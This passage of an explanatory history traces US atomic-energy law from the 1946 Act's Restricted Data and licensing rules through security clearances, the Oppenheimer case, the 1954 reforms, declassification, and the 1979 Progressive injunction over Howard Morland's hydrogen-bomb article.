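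Uranium and thorium ore came under looser control. A landowner could mine uranium without the commission's permission and still own it, but needed a licence to sell, deliver or export any significant quantity once it was out of the ground. The commission could guarantee prices, buy ore or take it with compensation. It could inspect land for deposits without the owner's consent, but needed consent for exploratory work such as drilling. On public land, the government reserved the uranium for itself, subject to existing claims. Miners could be paid for their work, plus a profit, but not for the value of the ore in the ground.

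The licensing rules protected prospectors because the commission needed more ore. The commission could require reports on ore stocks, for example, but not where reporting would discourage people from looking for new deposits.

### Weapons, reactors and foreign governments

Section 6 allowed the commission to make atomic weapons only with the president's express consent, which he had to renew every year. Nobody else could make or own one without authorization. The president could order the commission to hand weapons to the armed forces, or allow the forces to make their own. The civilian commission therefore had custody of the bombs unless the president decided otherwise.

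Civilian uses needed a licence under section 7, and Congress deliberately delayed the first ones. When a use became practical, the commission had to report to the president on its likely social, political, economic and international effects, and he passed the report to Congress. The commission could issue licences only after Congress had then been in session for ninety days. Licences were non-exclusive and revocable, and if one might foster a monopoly, the commission had to refuse it or attach conditions.

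The Act also prevented private electricity companies from owning full-size uranium reactors. An ordinary uranium reactor makes plutonium as it runs, and the commission could not license an activity that produced fissionable material as a by-product, apart from small-scale research and work under its own contracts. The commission could sell utilities the surplus energy from its own reactors.

Several sections restricted dealings with other countries. Private citizens could not import or export fissionable material, or take part in producing it abroad, even indirectly. The commission could not supply the material to a foreign government or license one to use it. Section 10 prohibited exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other nations until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that effective international safeguards existed. The act made no exception for Britain,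 whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

Congress wrote these limits while the United Nations was considering the American plan for international control. Under Section 8, any later treaty approved by the Senate, or international agreement approved by Congress, would override conflicting parts of the Act. But in September 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US negotiator, told Truman that no agreement was in sight, and the ban stayed in force.

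### Restricted Data and the idea of born secret

Section 10 defines Restricted Data as "all data" concerning the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material, or the use of fissionable material to produce power. It excludes data that the commission "from time to time determines may be published" without harming the country's defence and security.

To find out whether a piece of information was Restricted Data, a lawyer in 1947 needed to ask only two questions:

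1. Does the information concern one of the three subjects?
2. Has the commission decided that it may be published?

Under the Act, information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power was secret unless the Atomic Energy Commission had determined that it could be published safely. This applied even if no official had reviewed the information, marked it as secret or known that it existed. Lawyers and officials later called such information "born classified" or "born secret", although neither phrase appears in the Act.

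"All data" applied no matter who produced the information, so it covered a professor's calculation as well as a government report. Ordinary classification requires an official decision and government ownership or control of the information, but Restricted Data required neither. Quist calls both exceptions unique to Restricted Data.

The commission's only real power over the category was to release information from it. It could judge whether a document fell within the definition, but it could not add a fourth subject to the list. Information stayed secret under the Act until the commission acted, whereas under the presidential orders that govern ordinary classification, information stays unclassified if an official fails to decide. Quist describes the Act's test for release as severe.

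The subjects were broad. The third, power, covered civilian reactors that did not yet exist. The list did not include nuclear physics as such, but a measurement of how uranium absorbs neutrons could concern weapons, production and power at once.

Quist's *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information* points out that all atomic-energy information had already been "born classified" within the Manhattan Project. The wartime rules bound only people inside the project, and Congress extended the category to everyone else. For many years this rarely mattered in practice, because most American nuclear information came from the Atomic Energy Commission's facilities and few private discoveries tested the rule.

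Before receiving a research contract, a production contract or a licence under the Act, an applicant had to agree in writing not to let anyone see Restricted Data until the FBI had investigated that person's "character, associations, and loyalty" and the commission had decided that granting access would not endanger security. The commission's own employees also needed an FBI investigation, except in emergencies. People the Army had already cleared could keep working in the meantime.

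### Patents, inventions and penalties

A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights in return for a public description of the invention, and both the rights and the disclosure conflicted with the state's monopoly. Section 11 prohibited new patents on inventions useful only for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons, and cancelled existing ones with compensation. Inventors could patent inventions that also had other uses, but could not enforce those patents against use in production or weapons. Patent holders also had no rights against anyone using their inventions for nuclear research.

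The act treated inventors of civilian nuclear technology somewhat better. If a patented invention was important enough, the commission could declare it "affected with the public interest". The commission and its licensees could then use the invention for a reasonable royalty, and courts could not block them from using it.

Anyone who made an invention or discovery useful for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons also had to send the commission a complete description. The deadline was sixty days after finishing it or after first having reason to believe it was useful for either purpose, whichever was later. The inventor could instead file a patent application within the same period, and the head of the Patent Office had to notify the commission of all such applications. The reporting duty, like the secrecy rule, applied even to people with no connection to the government.

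The penalties depended on what an offender did and why.

| Offence | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing or acquiring Restricted Data | Intent to injure the United States | Death or life imprisonment if the jury recommended it; otherwise 20 years and $20,000 |
| Disclosing or acquiring Restricted Data | Intent to give a foreign nation an advantage | 20 years and $20,000 |
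| Disclosing Restricted Data | Reason to believe it would be used for either purpose | 10 years and $10,000 |
| Illegally producing or possessing fissionable material, or making weapons | Wilful | 5 years and $10,000 |
| Most other breaches, including failure to report an invention | Wilful | 2 years and $5,000 |

Someone who illegally produced fissionable material in order to injure the United States could also face execution. The FBI investigated all violations. Prosecutors could bring a case over Restricted Data only if the attorney general expressly directed it, after advising the commission. The commission could ask a court to stop someone who was "about to engage" in a violation. The government first used this power in 1979, against a magazine.

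### A physicist at home in 1947

Suppose that in 1947 a physicist with no government job, contract or clearance used published measurements to work out the critical mass of plutonium, the smallest amount that will sustain a chain reaction.

The result in the notebook concerns the manufacture of atomic weapons, so it is Restricted Data as soon as he works it out, unless the commission has already released that figure. He hasn't committed a crime, because he didn't need a licence for a calculation and the section on information punishes acquiring data only when the person intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Quist notes that someone could, in principle, produce Restricted Data and then be barred from possessing it for lack of a clearance. The 1946 text sets no specific penalty for this.

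The sixty-day reporting rule might have applied to the physicist. Whether a calculated number counted as a "discovery" was open to argument, but his was clearly useful for a weapon, so a cautious lawyer would have advised him to report it. The commission could also require reports on private nuclear research and inspect it. He could legally have burned the notebook, because the rule against destroying papers covered only those in use in government research, federally funded research or work with fissionable material, and only when the person meant harm. But burning it would not have removed any duty to report what he had found.

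If he sends the figure in a letter to a friend at an American university, his legal position depends on what he intends and has reason to believe. If he hopes to help a foreign government, he could face twenty years in prison. Without that hope, he could still face ten years if he has reason to believe the figure will be used to injure the United States or benefit another country.

If neither applies, the text of section 10 does not make the letter a crime. Quist summarises the Act more broadly, as prohibiting the passing of Restricted Data to unauthorised people once it exists. On a close reading, Congress made the information secret in all circumstances but punished only some disclosures of it. The physicist would still have to guess what a jury might think he had reason to believe. A letter to a colleague in Paris would be much more dangerous, because the law refers to "any foreign nation"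 and does not distinguish allies from enemies.

A number on its own is not an invention, so suppose he designs a bomb around it and applies for a patent. If he files in time, the application satisfies his duty to report. The Patent Office then tells the commission, which can read the application. He can't get a patent, because the design is useful only as a weapon. The commission may take over the invention, but must then pay him just compensation. If it doesn't take it over, he can ask for an award, which the commission may refuse. He has thirty days to challenge its decision in the federal appeals court in Washington.

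He is therefore still free to think and calculate, but he can't patent the design, and publishing the figure would be a serious legal risk. The state is entitled to a full description if the figure counts as a discovery, and it owes him payment only if it takes the invention.

### The dispute over the monopoly

The main argument for state control was that nobody could separate peaceful nuclear technology from weapons. Senator Johnson, the co-sponsor of the Army's bill, said in January 1946 that every physicist he could recall testifying had agreed on this. By his account of their evidence, making plutonium for a power station took a country about 75 per cent of the way to a bomb. Groves had told the same committee that obtaining the uranium or plutonium was the Manhattan Project's hardest task. If that was right, a private company making plutonium would have done most of the work of making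 a bomb, whatever it intended.

The argument was stronger because public money had built the industry, leaving little private property to seize. Millikin made a similar argument about patents.

These arguments support state ownership of plants and material much better than they support blanket secrecy. If material was the main obstacle, the government could have guarded it and let scientists publish more, but Congress chose to control both material and information. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, which State Department advisers completed in March 1946, proposed guarding material internationally, with a United Nations body controlling the world's uranium and inspecting facilities that used it. Wellerstein stresses that the plan relied on physical control of materials and explicitly not on secrecy.

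Congress restricted all information in the three subjects partly because senators had tried to separate basic science from technical know-how and found no clear line. It left the commission to release what was safe. This avoided the risk of releasing something dangerous by mistake, but people who wanted to publish bore the whole burden when it was unclear whether information was safe.

The critics thought this would seriously harm science, and some warned that strict control of basic research would slow the development of atomic energy and so damage the country. Quist quotes two authors who compared the system to a tribe that fears someone will steal or copy the image of its war god. The tribe builds a walled temple for the image, and the attendants may never look at the whole of it or talk about what they have seen. They meant this as an insult, but it describes the system's compartments,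 clearances and severe penalties fairly accurately.

The critics were right that Congress had restricted scientific communication, even among people who had never worked for the government. Supporters could point to section 10, which encouraged the "free interchange of ideas and criticisms" that science needs, and section 3, which limited secrecy clauses in research contracts. But the Act put defence and security ahead of sharing information when the two conflicted. How severely the restrictions affected people outside government would depend on how much information the commission released.

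McMahon defended the mixture of openness and severity, saying that searching for a policy between the two extremes would produce rational discussion. Wellerstein plainly finds this explanation naive. By the time of the vote, the scientists' objections had little support in Congress. Wellerstein writes that the strongest political opposition came from members who thought the bill too lax, and the April changes satisfied the War Department and most of these members.

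The commission first met in November 1946, at Oak Ridge, and adopted the Army's declassification system. It had to run laboratories and production plants that had deteriorated since the end of the war. Congress had acknowledged in section 1 of the act that nobody could yet predict the effects of civilian atomic energy and that the law would need revision from time to time.

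## 1947 to 1954: state laboratories and security clearances

On Truman's order, the Army handed the bomb programme to the Atomic Energy Commission at midnight on 31 December 1946. The commission ran the system Congress had designed, with few changes to the law before 1954, and American peacetime control of nuclear technology was never stricter than in these years.

### What the commission inherited

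The Atomic Energy Commission (1947) told Congress in its first report that in December 1946 the Army's Manhattan District had more than 5,000 employees, and its contractors had more than 50,000 people running the plants and laboratories. The three largest sites were in Tennessee, Washington state and New Mexico.

| Site | Land | Work | Operator at the start of 1947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | 59,000 acres | Separating uranium-235; general nuclear research | Tennessee Eastman and Carbide & Carbon Chemicals (separation plants); Monsanto Chemical (laboratory) |
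| Hanford | Nearly 400,000 acres | Making plutonium | General Electric |
| Los Alamos | 45,000 acres | Designing weapons | University of California |

To pay for this, Truman withdrew $506 million from the War Department's accounts. The FBI, which now had to investigate the programme's staff, received $5 million. The commission got the rest, and $264 million of it went immediately to cover contracts and other commitments the Army had made. For fiscal year 1948, Truman asked Congress for $250 million to spend and authority to sign contracts for another $250 million.

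Work at all three sites had slowed after the war. According to the Nuclear Museum, it picked up after Truman promised in March 1947 to contain communism, and by that summer the commission was responsible for maintaining the supply of fissionable material and increasing weapons research. It began a large expansion at Hanford, including new chemical processing plants. It told the public nothing about the weapons work at Los Alamos and briefed the Joint Committee in secret sessions.

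### How the state owned laboratories that it did not run

The Atomic Energy Commission kept the Army's system of government-owned, contractor-operated sites, in which the state owns and pays for a laboratory or plant and a university or company runs it. The commission ran none of its major production or research programmes directly. On 31 May 1947 the programme employed 41,513 people, but only 4,133 of them were on the commission's payroll, and fewer than 200 of those worked in Washington. The commission's *Second Semiannual Report to the Congress* (1947) counted more than 100 contractors and several hundred subcontractors.

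The government owned the buildings and equipment at the main sites and, by law, the fissionable material. It also controlled the results. A laboratory could publish nuclear research only after officials found no Restricted Data in the paper or declassified what they found. The commission filed patent applications itself, and most of them contained Restricted Data. By mid-1947 it had declassified about 200, and just over ten had become ordinary patents.

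The contractor recruited, employed and paid the scientists and plant workers, and the government reimbursed the cost. Workers at Oak Ridge elected a union, but the commission reviewed wage rates and approved the labour contracts. It admitted that its demands for secrecy and uninterrupted work greatly limited what unions and managers could bargain over.

The president set production targets on the advice of the armed forces. The commission turned these targets into assignments, and its field offices supervised them. Within a general assignment, research contractors had considerable freedom to choose specific problems, hire scientists and obtain equipment. To help them recruit, the commission began to guarantee key scientists three years' salary in some contracts. Los Alamos also did fundamental physics, although weapons were its priority.

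The government owned the plants, so it could change operators without moving anything. In May 1947 Carbide, which already ran one Oak Ridge plant, took over Tennessee Eastman's separation plant there. Having one company run both reduced overheads. The operation of the Oak Ridge laboratory was less settled. DuPont operated the laboratory for the University of Chicago until the university withdrew in July 1945 and Monsanto took over, according to Y-12, one of the Oak Ridge plants. In 1947 the commission was looking for a replacement for Monsanto.

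The government was also the landlord at Oak Ridge, where some 36,000 people lived in houses it had built, most of them temporary. Officials decided which shopkeepers could use the few store buildings, and the government covered the hospital's deficit of several hundred thousand dollars a year. The commission argued that good people would not come to work in isolated towns without normal services.

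This account of a cooperative partnership comes mostly from the commission's own reports to Congress, which had not yet approved the commission's 1948 budget. Even so, contractors clearly managed people and chose methods, while the state owned the assets, set the goals and decided who could work with secrets.

### Getting a Q clearance

The Atomic Energy Act required an investigation of everyone who needed access to Restricted Data, but most of the federal government checked its staff much less closely. *An Administrative History of Personnel Security Programs in the Atomic Energy Commission* (Wulf 1976) describes how a presidential commission reported in March 1947 that agencies had relied almost entirely on the oath and affidavit that new employees signed. An earlier search for subversives in government, which the Justice Department reported on in 1942, had reviewed several thousand complaints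 and led to 36 dismissals.

The commission issued its own procedure in February 1947. With some later changes, it worked like this:

1. The applicant completed a detailed personal security questionnaire.
2. The local security office sent the forms to Washington, which passed them to the FBI.
3. FBI agents looked into the applicant's background and interviewed people who knew the applicant. For construction workers, the FBI usually only checked its central files.
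4. Security officers read the report. If it contained nothing adverse, they granted clearance. They read it a second time if it contained minor adverse information, and could still grant clearance.
5. If the information was serious, they held the case for further investigation or a decision by the general manager. A few cases went to the commissioners.

The full clearance was called a Q clearance. The need-to-know rule still applied, so two scientists in the same laboratory could both hold Q clearances and still not be allowed to discuss their results. After the 1954 Act, the commission added a lighter L clearance for people who needed only information classified as Confidential.

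By July 1947 the FBI had investigated about 6,500 applicants and re-investigated 1,500 people whom the Army had cleared. According to its records, the commission's Santa Fe office, which administered the weapons programme in the field, requested roughly 32,000 investigations in the three years to June 1953. It handled an estimated 700 doubtful cases, and 56 of those went to a formal hearing. Officials granted clearance in 28 of the 56 and refused it in 18, two ended without a decision, and eight were still pending.

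The clearance system kept out more people than it formally refused. Between January 1949 and June 1951, Holmes & Narver, an engineering contractor recruiting for work overseas, obtained about 2,900 Q clearances and 4,100 lesser approvals. About 1,500 other cases ended with neither a clearance nor a refusal. Some of these applicants failed the medical examination, and others withdrew, perhaps to avoid the investigation.

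The Act named only character, associations and loyalty as grounds for judging people. In April 1948 the general manager gave officials nine interim criteria for judging adverse information, and the commission published a fuller set in January 1949. Some kinds of conduct created a presumption that the person was a security risk. For others, officials considered how serious the conduct was, how long ago it had happened and the person's current attitude toward it. Some cases concerned habits and character rather than loyalty.

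A commission employee who was refused clearance lost the job. A contractor's employee lost only access to Restricted Data and could stay if the employer had other work. Such work was not easy to find in a laboratory where most of the work was secret.

The Army had allowed no appeal against these decisions. In July 1947 the commission set up a Personnel Security Review Board of five prominent citizens, but its members resigned in the summer of 1948, and the commission did not announce a permanent replacement until March 1949. From April 1948 an employee whose clearance was in doubt received written reasons, in as much detail as security allowed. He could reply in writing and appear before a local board with a lawyer and witnesses. If the local board recommended against him, he could appeal to the Review Board in Washington. Both boards only advised, and the general manager made the final decision.

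Applicants had no right to a hearing until September 1950. Even then, an accused person could not question an informant whose identity the FBI considered confidential, so he might have to rebut an allegation without knowing who had made it.

The system was also slow. In 1949 the Joint Committee criticised the commission for letting some people start work before the FBI finished investigating them, although very few of those emergency clearances were later revoked. In April 1952 Congress gave most investigations of contractors' staff to the Civil Service Commission. The FBI continued to investigate people in the most sensitive posts and any case that raised doubts about loyalty.

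### The case of J. Robert Oppenheimer

Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war, became chairman of the commission's scientific advisory committee in January 1947. By 1953 he was only an occasional consultant, but he still had a Q clearance. On 23 December 1953 the commission notified him that it had suspended the clearance and gave him a list of allegations.

Most of the allegations concerned his Communist friends, relatives and causes in the late 1930s and early 1940s. He had also given security officers inconsistent accounts of an approach in 1943, when a friend told him of a way to pass information to the Soviet Union. Another allegation was that he had opposed developing the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon in which a fission explosion sets off nuclear fusion, even after Truman ordered the work to proceed.

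A three-member board chaired by Gordon Gray, a former secretary of the Army, heard the case in April and May 1954. Oppenheimer had lawyers and called witnesses, but the board members had read FBI files that his lawyers could not see. The board found him loyal but recommended, by two votes to one, that the commission not restore his clearance. The commission's general manager, Kenneth Nichols, who had been the Army's district engineer on the Manhattan Project, agreed with the majority.

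The commission voted 4 to 1 against Oppenheimer on 28 June 1954, two days before his consulting contract expired. Henry Smyth, who wrote the Smyth Report, dissented. In its published decision, the Atomic Energy Commission (1954) said that Oppenheimer's associations had lasted too long to pass as chance revivals of old friendships, and that it had attached no importance to his opinions in the 1949 debate over the hydrogen bomb. The second claim is hard to accept fully, since his opposition to the weapon was among the allegations he had to answer.

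Officials had known about most of Oppenheimer's Communist associations for years. Groves had cleared him in 1943 because the project could not do without him, and the Atomic Energy Commission had reviewed his file in 1947 and let him continue. In 1954 Nichols argued that Oppenheimer was "far from being indispensable". Commissioner Eugene Zuckert wrote in the commission's published opinions that the commissioners had to decide by the needs of 1954, not those of 1920, 1930 or 1940. On that view a clearance was never final, and officials could end a career over facts they had once accepted if the political climate changed or the person became less useful.

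The decision ended Oppenheimer's role as a government adviser on nuclear matters. In December 2022 the Energy Secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision, saying the process had been flawed.

### Britain and Canada shut out

Britain and Canada lost the most from the ban on exchanging nuclear information with other countries. During the war, British scientists had worked on the bomb, and Canada had supplied uranium and hosted a joint reactor project. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed at Quebec in 1943 to pool their countries' work, but the agreement was secret, and most members of Congress did not know of it when they passed the Act.

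In August 1945 the Americans obtained approval for the Smyth Report from James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the project. Less than two years later, in March 1947, according to Quist, the commission told its reviewers in a bulletin that on certain topics, a fact's publication in a foreign country since the previous March did not justify releasing it. An American laboratory might therefore have to keep secret something that anyone could read in a British journal.

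British ministers decided in January 1947 to build their own bomb, and Britain tested one in October 1952. Canada developed its own reactors at Chalk River, in Ontario. In January 1948 the United States, Britain and Canada agreed to exchange information in a few areas, such as health and safety, far less than in their wartime partnership. The arrest of the spy Klaus Fuchs in early 1950 made members of Congress even less willing to share information.

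Congress relaxed the ban in *Public Law 235* (1951), which Truman approved on 30 October 1951. The commission could now give another country Restricted Data on processing uranium, developing reactors and producing fissionable material. It could also authorise Americans to help produce fissionable material abroad if the president found that this would not harm national security. Every exchange of information had to meet strict conditions:

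- the commissioners agreed unanimously that it would substantially promote American security and not endanger it;
- it included nothing about designing or making weapons;
- the other country did not threaten the United States and protected secrets adequately;
- the president approved it in writing, after a written recommendation from the National Security Council;
- the Joint Committee had the details for thirty days while Congress was in session.

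A single commissioner could therefore block an exchange. The amendment treated Britain and Canada like any other friendly country and did not mention either by name. It was more useful to Canada, which wanted reactors and had no weapons programme, than to Britain, which still had to design its bomb alone.

### What secrecy cost

Many of the officials who enforced secrecy acknowledged that it did damage. Groves told a Senate committee in February 1946 that scientists would do better work if they knew more about related fields, but that military security mattered more. That August the senior scientists who reviewed documents for release warned him that nobody could keep the facts of nature secret for long. They thought even trying for a year or two was bad for the country. The commission told Congress in July 1947 that "to overconfine today's knowledge is to stifle the development which would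 provide security tomorrow."

*Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, a chapter written largely for the Department of Energy's classification staff, describes how the damage occurred. Scientists wasted effort repeating work they did not know others had done. Mistakes were more likely to survive because few people could check a secret report, and perhaps none of them was an expert in its subject. Need-to-know rules prevented the informal conversations through which researchers usually learn about new methods, and scientists who could not publish found it harder to earn their peers' respect.

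The commission had trouble recruiting for the same reason. In 1949 it said that many scientists believed a job in the atomic programme would mean doing only secret research and giving up publishing. Protecting the sites was expensive too. In 1950 the main installations under the Santa Fe office had one guard for every seven employees with Q clearances. Better alarms, fences and planning reduced that to about one for every 17 by mid-1953.

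The commission also withheld information about radioactive fallout from weapons tests in the 1950s and 1960s, which probably did much to destroy the public's trust in it.

Most of this evidence is the judgement of people involved, because nobody could run a second atomic programme without secrecy and compare the two. The closest comparison is with microwave electronics and computing, where the government released its wartime research in 1946. This reportedly increased the American lead considerably. But neither field gave a rival the means to destroy a city, so openness was much less risky.

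The commission tried to limit the damage. In 1947 about 120 scientists and engineers reviewed some 1,200 documents and recommended releasing more than 1,000 of them. In 1948 the commission let laboratory directors publish papers in certain fields without sending each one to Washington, if they found no Restricted Data in it. It also planned a 100-volume technical record of the atomic programme and expected to publish about half. But the Act's test for release was hard to meet, because almost any technical fact might help an adversary a little.

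There was a serious case for accepting these drawbacks. Secrecy forced rivals to spend time and money finding things out for themselves. Withholding Fermi's graphite measurement may have slowed the German programme, and the Manhattan Project succeeded despite strictly compartmentalising information.

Espionage made the case more persuasive to the public. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and Fuchs confessed to spying a few months later. In 1951 a court convicted Julius and Ethel Rosenberg of conspiring to pass secrets to the Soviets, and the government executed them in 1953. These cases were strong evidence that Soviet intelligence wanted and could obtain American nuclear secrets.

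The espionage cases were better evidence for some controls than for others. Fuchs had official access, so more thorough background checks and tighter compartments might have stopped him or limited what he could pass on. Classifying the calculations of an American physicist who had never worked for the government would have made no difference. Prosecuting spies could also require disclosing secrets, and the government had to declassify some Restricted Data to try the Rosenbergs in open court.

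## 1954 to 1979: private licences, private ownership and a court challenge

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* came into force on 30 August 1954 and replaced the whole text of the 1946 act. Quist traces the law to two of President Eisenhower's aims. He wanted American industry to build nuclear power stations, and he had offered to share civilian nuclear technology with other countries through a programme called Atoms for Peace. Private companies could now own reactors, patent most nuclear inventions and read some of the government's secrets. The government still owned all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, and nuclear information was still secret until officials released it.

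### Private reactors under licence

From 1954 a company with a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission could own a full-size power reactor, which the 1946 Act had not allowed. The commission could not issue commercial licences for a type of reactor until it had found in writing that the type had practical value for industry. In the meantime companies could apply for research licences, which covered plants meant to demonstrate that value. Congress told the commission to regulate these plants as lightly as safety and defence allowed.

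A commercial licence lasted up to forty years and gave no exclusive rights. The commission had to refuse a licence to any company it had reason to believe was under foreign ownership or control, and to any applicant whose licence would, in its opinion, harm national defence or public safety. It also had to ask the attorney general whether a proposed licence raised antitrust problems, and he had at most ninety days to answer. The people at the controls of a reactor needed their own licences.

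A utility that decided in 1956 to build a demonstration reactor would have needed classified data to design it. The company could apply to the commission for an access permit, but its staff still needed clearance before they saw any Restricted Data. The L clearance was easier to get because it required only a check with national agencies. According to Quist, the commission could now classify most of the information that industry wanted as Confidential, which the L clearance covered.

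The utility would then have needed a construction permit, an operating licence and fuel. The commission supplied enriched uranium and could charge for its use, but the government still owned it. The government also owned the plutonium that formed in the fuel, and the commission paid the utility a "fair price" for producing it. If Congress declared war or a national emergency, the commission could take back the fuel or order the reactor to operate, with compensation for any damage.

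Congress also narrowed the patent ban to inventions useful only in weapons, so an inventor could now patent a process for producing plutonium. Anyone whose application had failed under the broader ban of 1946 had a year to revive it. Inventors still had to report nuclear inventions, but they had ninety days instead of sixty. Anything invented under a commission contract belonged to the commission unless it waived its claim. For important civilian patents with application dates before September 1959, the commission could make the owner license the invention to others for a reasonable royalty, so a company that entered the industry early could not use a key patent from that period to shut out competitors.

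The president could also authorise the commission to give another country Restricted Data on reactors, on producing fissionable material and on industrial uses. The commissioners no longer had to agree unanimously, which the 1951 amendment had required. The other country had to guarantee that it would protect the data and would not use any material it received for weapons or other military purposes. The proposed agreement then went to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy for thirty days.

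The Defense Department could also tell allies about the size, weight and effects of American weapons to help them plan and train, but not how to design or build the weapons. Congress loosened that restriction in 1958, and the United States and Britain began to exchange weapon design information.

### Private ownership of nuclear fuel

In the 1954 Act, Congress renamed fissionable material "special nuclear material" and declared that federal ownership of all such material in the country was "essential to the common defense and security". Congress withdrew that finding in the *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act*, which President Johnson signed on 26 August 1964.

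According to the notes to the US Code, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, Congress repealed the section that had given the government ownership and ended any government title based only on that section. The government kept whatever it had acquired in other ways, such as by buying it. Congress also rewrote the Act's statement of purpose so that government control extended to material "whether owned by the Government or others".

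The commission kept all its regulatory powers. A utility could own enriched uranium after 1964, but it still needed a commission licence to possess it and had to follow the commission's safety and security rules. *AEC Regulation of Privately Owned Special Nuclear Material* (1966), by the commission official Lyall Johnson, accordingly describes the law as ending "mandatory" government ownership.

The change took effect in stages. From January 1969 the commission could enrich uranium for private and foreign customers under long-term contracts. From mid-1973 power companies had to own their reactor fuel instead of leasing it from the government, so private ownership had gone from illegal to compulsory in nine years. The commission kept its enrichment plants in Tennessee, Kentucky and Ohio, and so continued to run the hardest step in making the fuel.

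### How officials released information by category

The definition of Restricted Data hardly changed in 1954 and still covered private discoveries. But Congress relaxed the test for releasing information, so that the commission had to find only that publication would not cause "undue risk". According to Quist, one of the commission's directors of classification had found the earlier test hard to meet.

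The commission decided what to release, but it shared decisions about information on the military use of weapons with the Defense Department. If they disagreed, the president decided. Scientists and engineers then judged individual documents against the commission's guides. Congress abolished the commission in the mid-1970s. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the regulation of civilian reactors, while most authority over secrets went to a research agency and then, in October 1977, to the Department of Energy. An assistant secretary there held the power to declassify that had once belonged to five commissioners.

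The Department of Energy estimated in the mid-1990s that its predecessors had declassified all basic atomic science by 1953 and all information on civilian nuclear power by 1959. It also estimated that about half of the information on separating uranium isotopes was public by 1989, and about half of the information on weapon technology by 1993.

The release of reactor technology began in April 1955. Over the next ten months, 35 scientists and engineers at Oak Ridge reviewed 30,773 secret reports that might interest industry. They declassified 10,916 and downgraded another 8,574 to Confidential. A second review in 1957 covered 18,677 reports and released nearly half.

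Civilian and military knowledge sometimes overlapped. By 1960 nearly all the technology for isolating and handling plutonium was public because the power industry needed it, even though the same methods can separate plutonium for bombs. In 1967 the commission reaffirmed secrecy for weapons, naval reactors and the known ways of enriching uranium, and extended it to any future method of isotope separation that showed real promise of producing bomb material in quantity. By the end of 1972 only the programmes for weapons, naval propulsion and the separation of uranium and lithium isotopes still involved much secrecy.

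The commission also tried to clear its backlog of old documents. Between 1971 and 1978 its reviewers and their successors examined about 2.8 million documents and declassified about 1.46 million. Releasing a document normally required two reviews, but this programme required only one. At Los Alamos in early 1973, about 25 people reviewed 388,092 documents in 33 days, or roughly 470 per person per day. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found that 6 per cent of the documents declassified there that year should have stayed secret. In May 1978 a member of the public with no clearance found one of these wrongly declassified documents, a report containing weapon design information, in the open section of the Los Alamos library.

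### Howard Morland's article

*The Progressive*, a left-leaning monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000, published many articles on the nuclear arms race. In 1978 its editors asked Howard Morland to investigate government secrecy. Morland was a freelance writer and Air Force veteran who had taken only a few undergraduate science courses. *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981) describes how he spent six months reading, interviewing Energy Department officials, and visiting weapons factories and museums. He had no access to classified documents. His article explained the principles of the hydrogen bomb to show that the secrecy around it was a sham that kept the public out of the debate.

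The magazine sent a draft to four physicists who later wrote *Born Secret*. They worked at Argonne, a government laboratory that did not design weapons. They found serious technical errors and several plausible ideas that were new to them. The draft gave no sizes or proportions, and they judged that a country starting from it would still need a multibillion-dollar programme to build a bomb. Most of them thought publication would do no harm, but George Stanford worried that it might reduce the bomb's mystique and prompt research that nobody would otherwise have begun.

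Another reviewer, a graduate student, showed his copy to George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rathjens urged the magazine not to publish and, when the editors refused, sent the draft to the Energy Department. The editors then submitted their final version and asked the department to confirm that it was accurate.

The article reached the department on 27 February 1979. On 1 March the department's general counsel telephoned the editors and told them that it contained Restricted Data. The next day an assistant secretary offered to help them rewrite the secret portions so that the rest could appear. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer answered that it would publish unless the government obtained a court order. The government sued the following day, and on 9 March the trial judge, Robert Warren, temporarily barred publication. These dates come from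 his findings in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979).

### The injunction

The Atomic Energy Act banned disclosing Restricted Data with reason to believe that it would be used against the United States or to benefit a foreign nation. The government relied on this ban and on its power to ask a court to stop a violation in advance. Its lawyers conceded that some of the article's contents were already public, but argued that a writer who gathers and combines public facts can produce something secret if the result threatens immediate and irreparable harm to the country.

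The magazine's lawyers answered that anyone could find the facts, and that other countries either had them or could get them. They argued that the First Amendment barred the government from censoring the press in peacetime based on a guess about harm. According to EBSCO's account, the experts agreed that the article was accurate but disagreed about the danger.

Warren granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He believed it was the first American order of its kind against a publication. Eight years earlier the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren treated this case differently because the papers were historical, the government had shown little danger from them beyond embarrassment, and Congress had passed a specific law against disclosing nuclear data. He compared the article to a report of wartime troop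 movements, which the Supreme Court had suggested in 1931 a government could suppress.

He did not think anyone could build a hydrogen bomb from the article, because the work needed large industry and skilled scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. As an example of how much one idea can matter, he cited the French physicists of the late 1930s, whose equations did not fully account for neutrons from fission causing further fissions. By his account, nobody noticed for about a year.

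Warren weighed the harm that each possible mistake could do. A mistaken injunction would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court could correct it. Wrongly allowing publication could contribute to a thermonuclear war, which nobody could correct. The weakness of this argument is that a bad enough outcome can seem to justify almost any restriction, however unlikely the outcome is. Warren's findings about likelihood were cautious. He found that the article "could" speed up a weapons programme and "could materially reduce" the time some countries needed to develop a thermonuclear weapon.

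Warren had proposed a panel to the parties, as the Federation of American Scientists had suggested. Two weapons scientists, two representatives of the press and a respected lawyer or retired judge would try to agree on deletions within ten days. The parties did not accept the proposal.

The defence asked him to reconsider in June, with new evidence. An investigator for the American Civil Liberties Union, who had found the misplaced report in 1978, had found another on the open shelves at Los Alamos. Both sides agreed that one of these reports revealed all three concepts that the government called the essential secret. The court named these concepts as separate stages, compression and radiation coupling. The *Milwaukee Sentinel* and other publications had also printed partial accounts.

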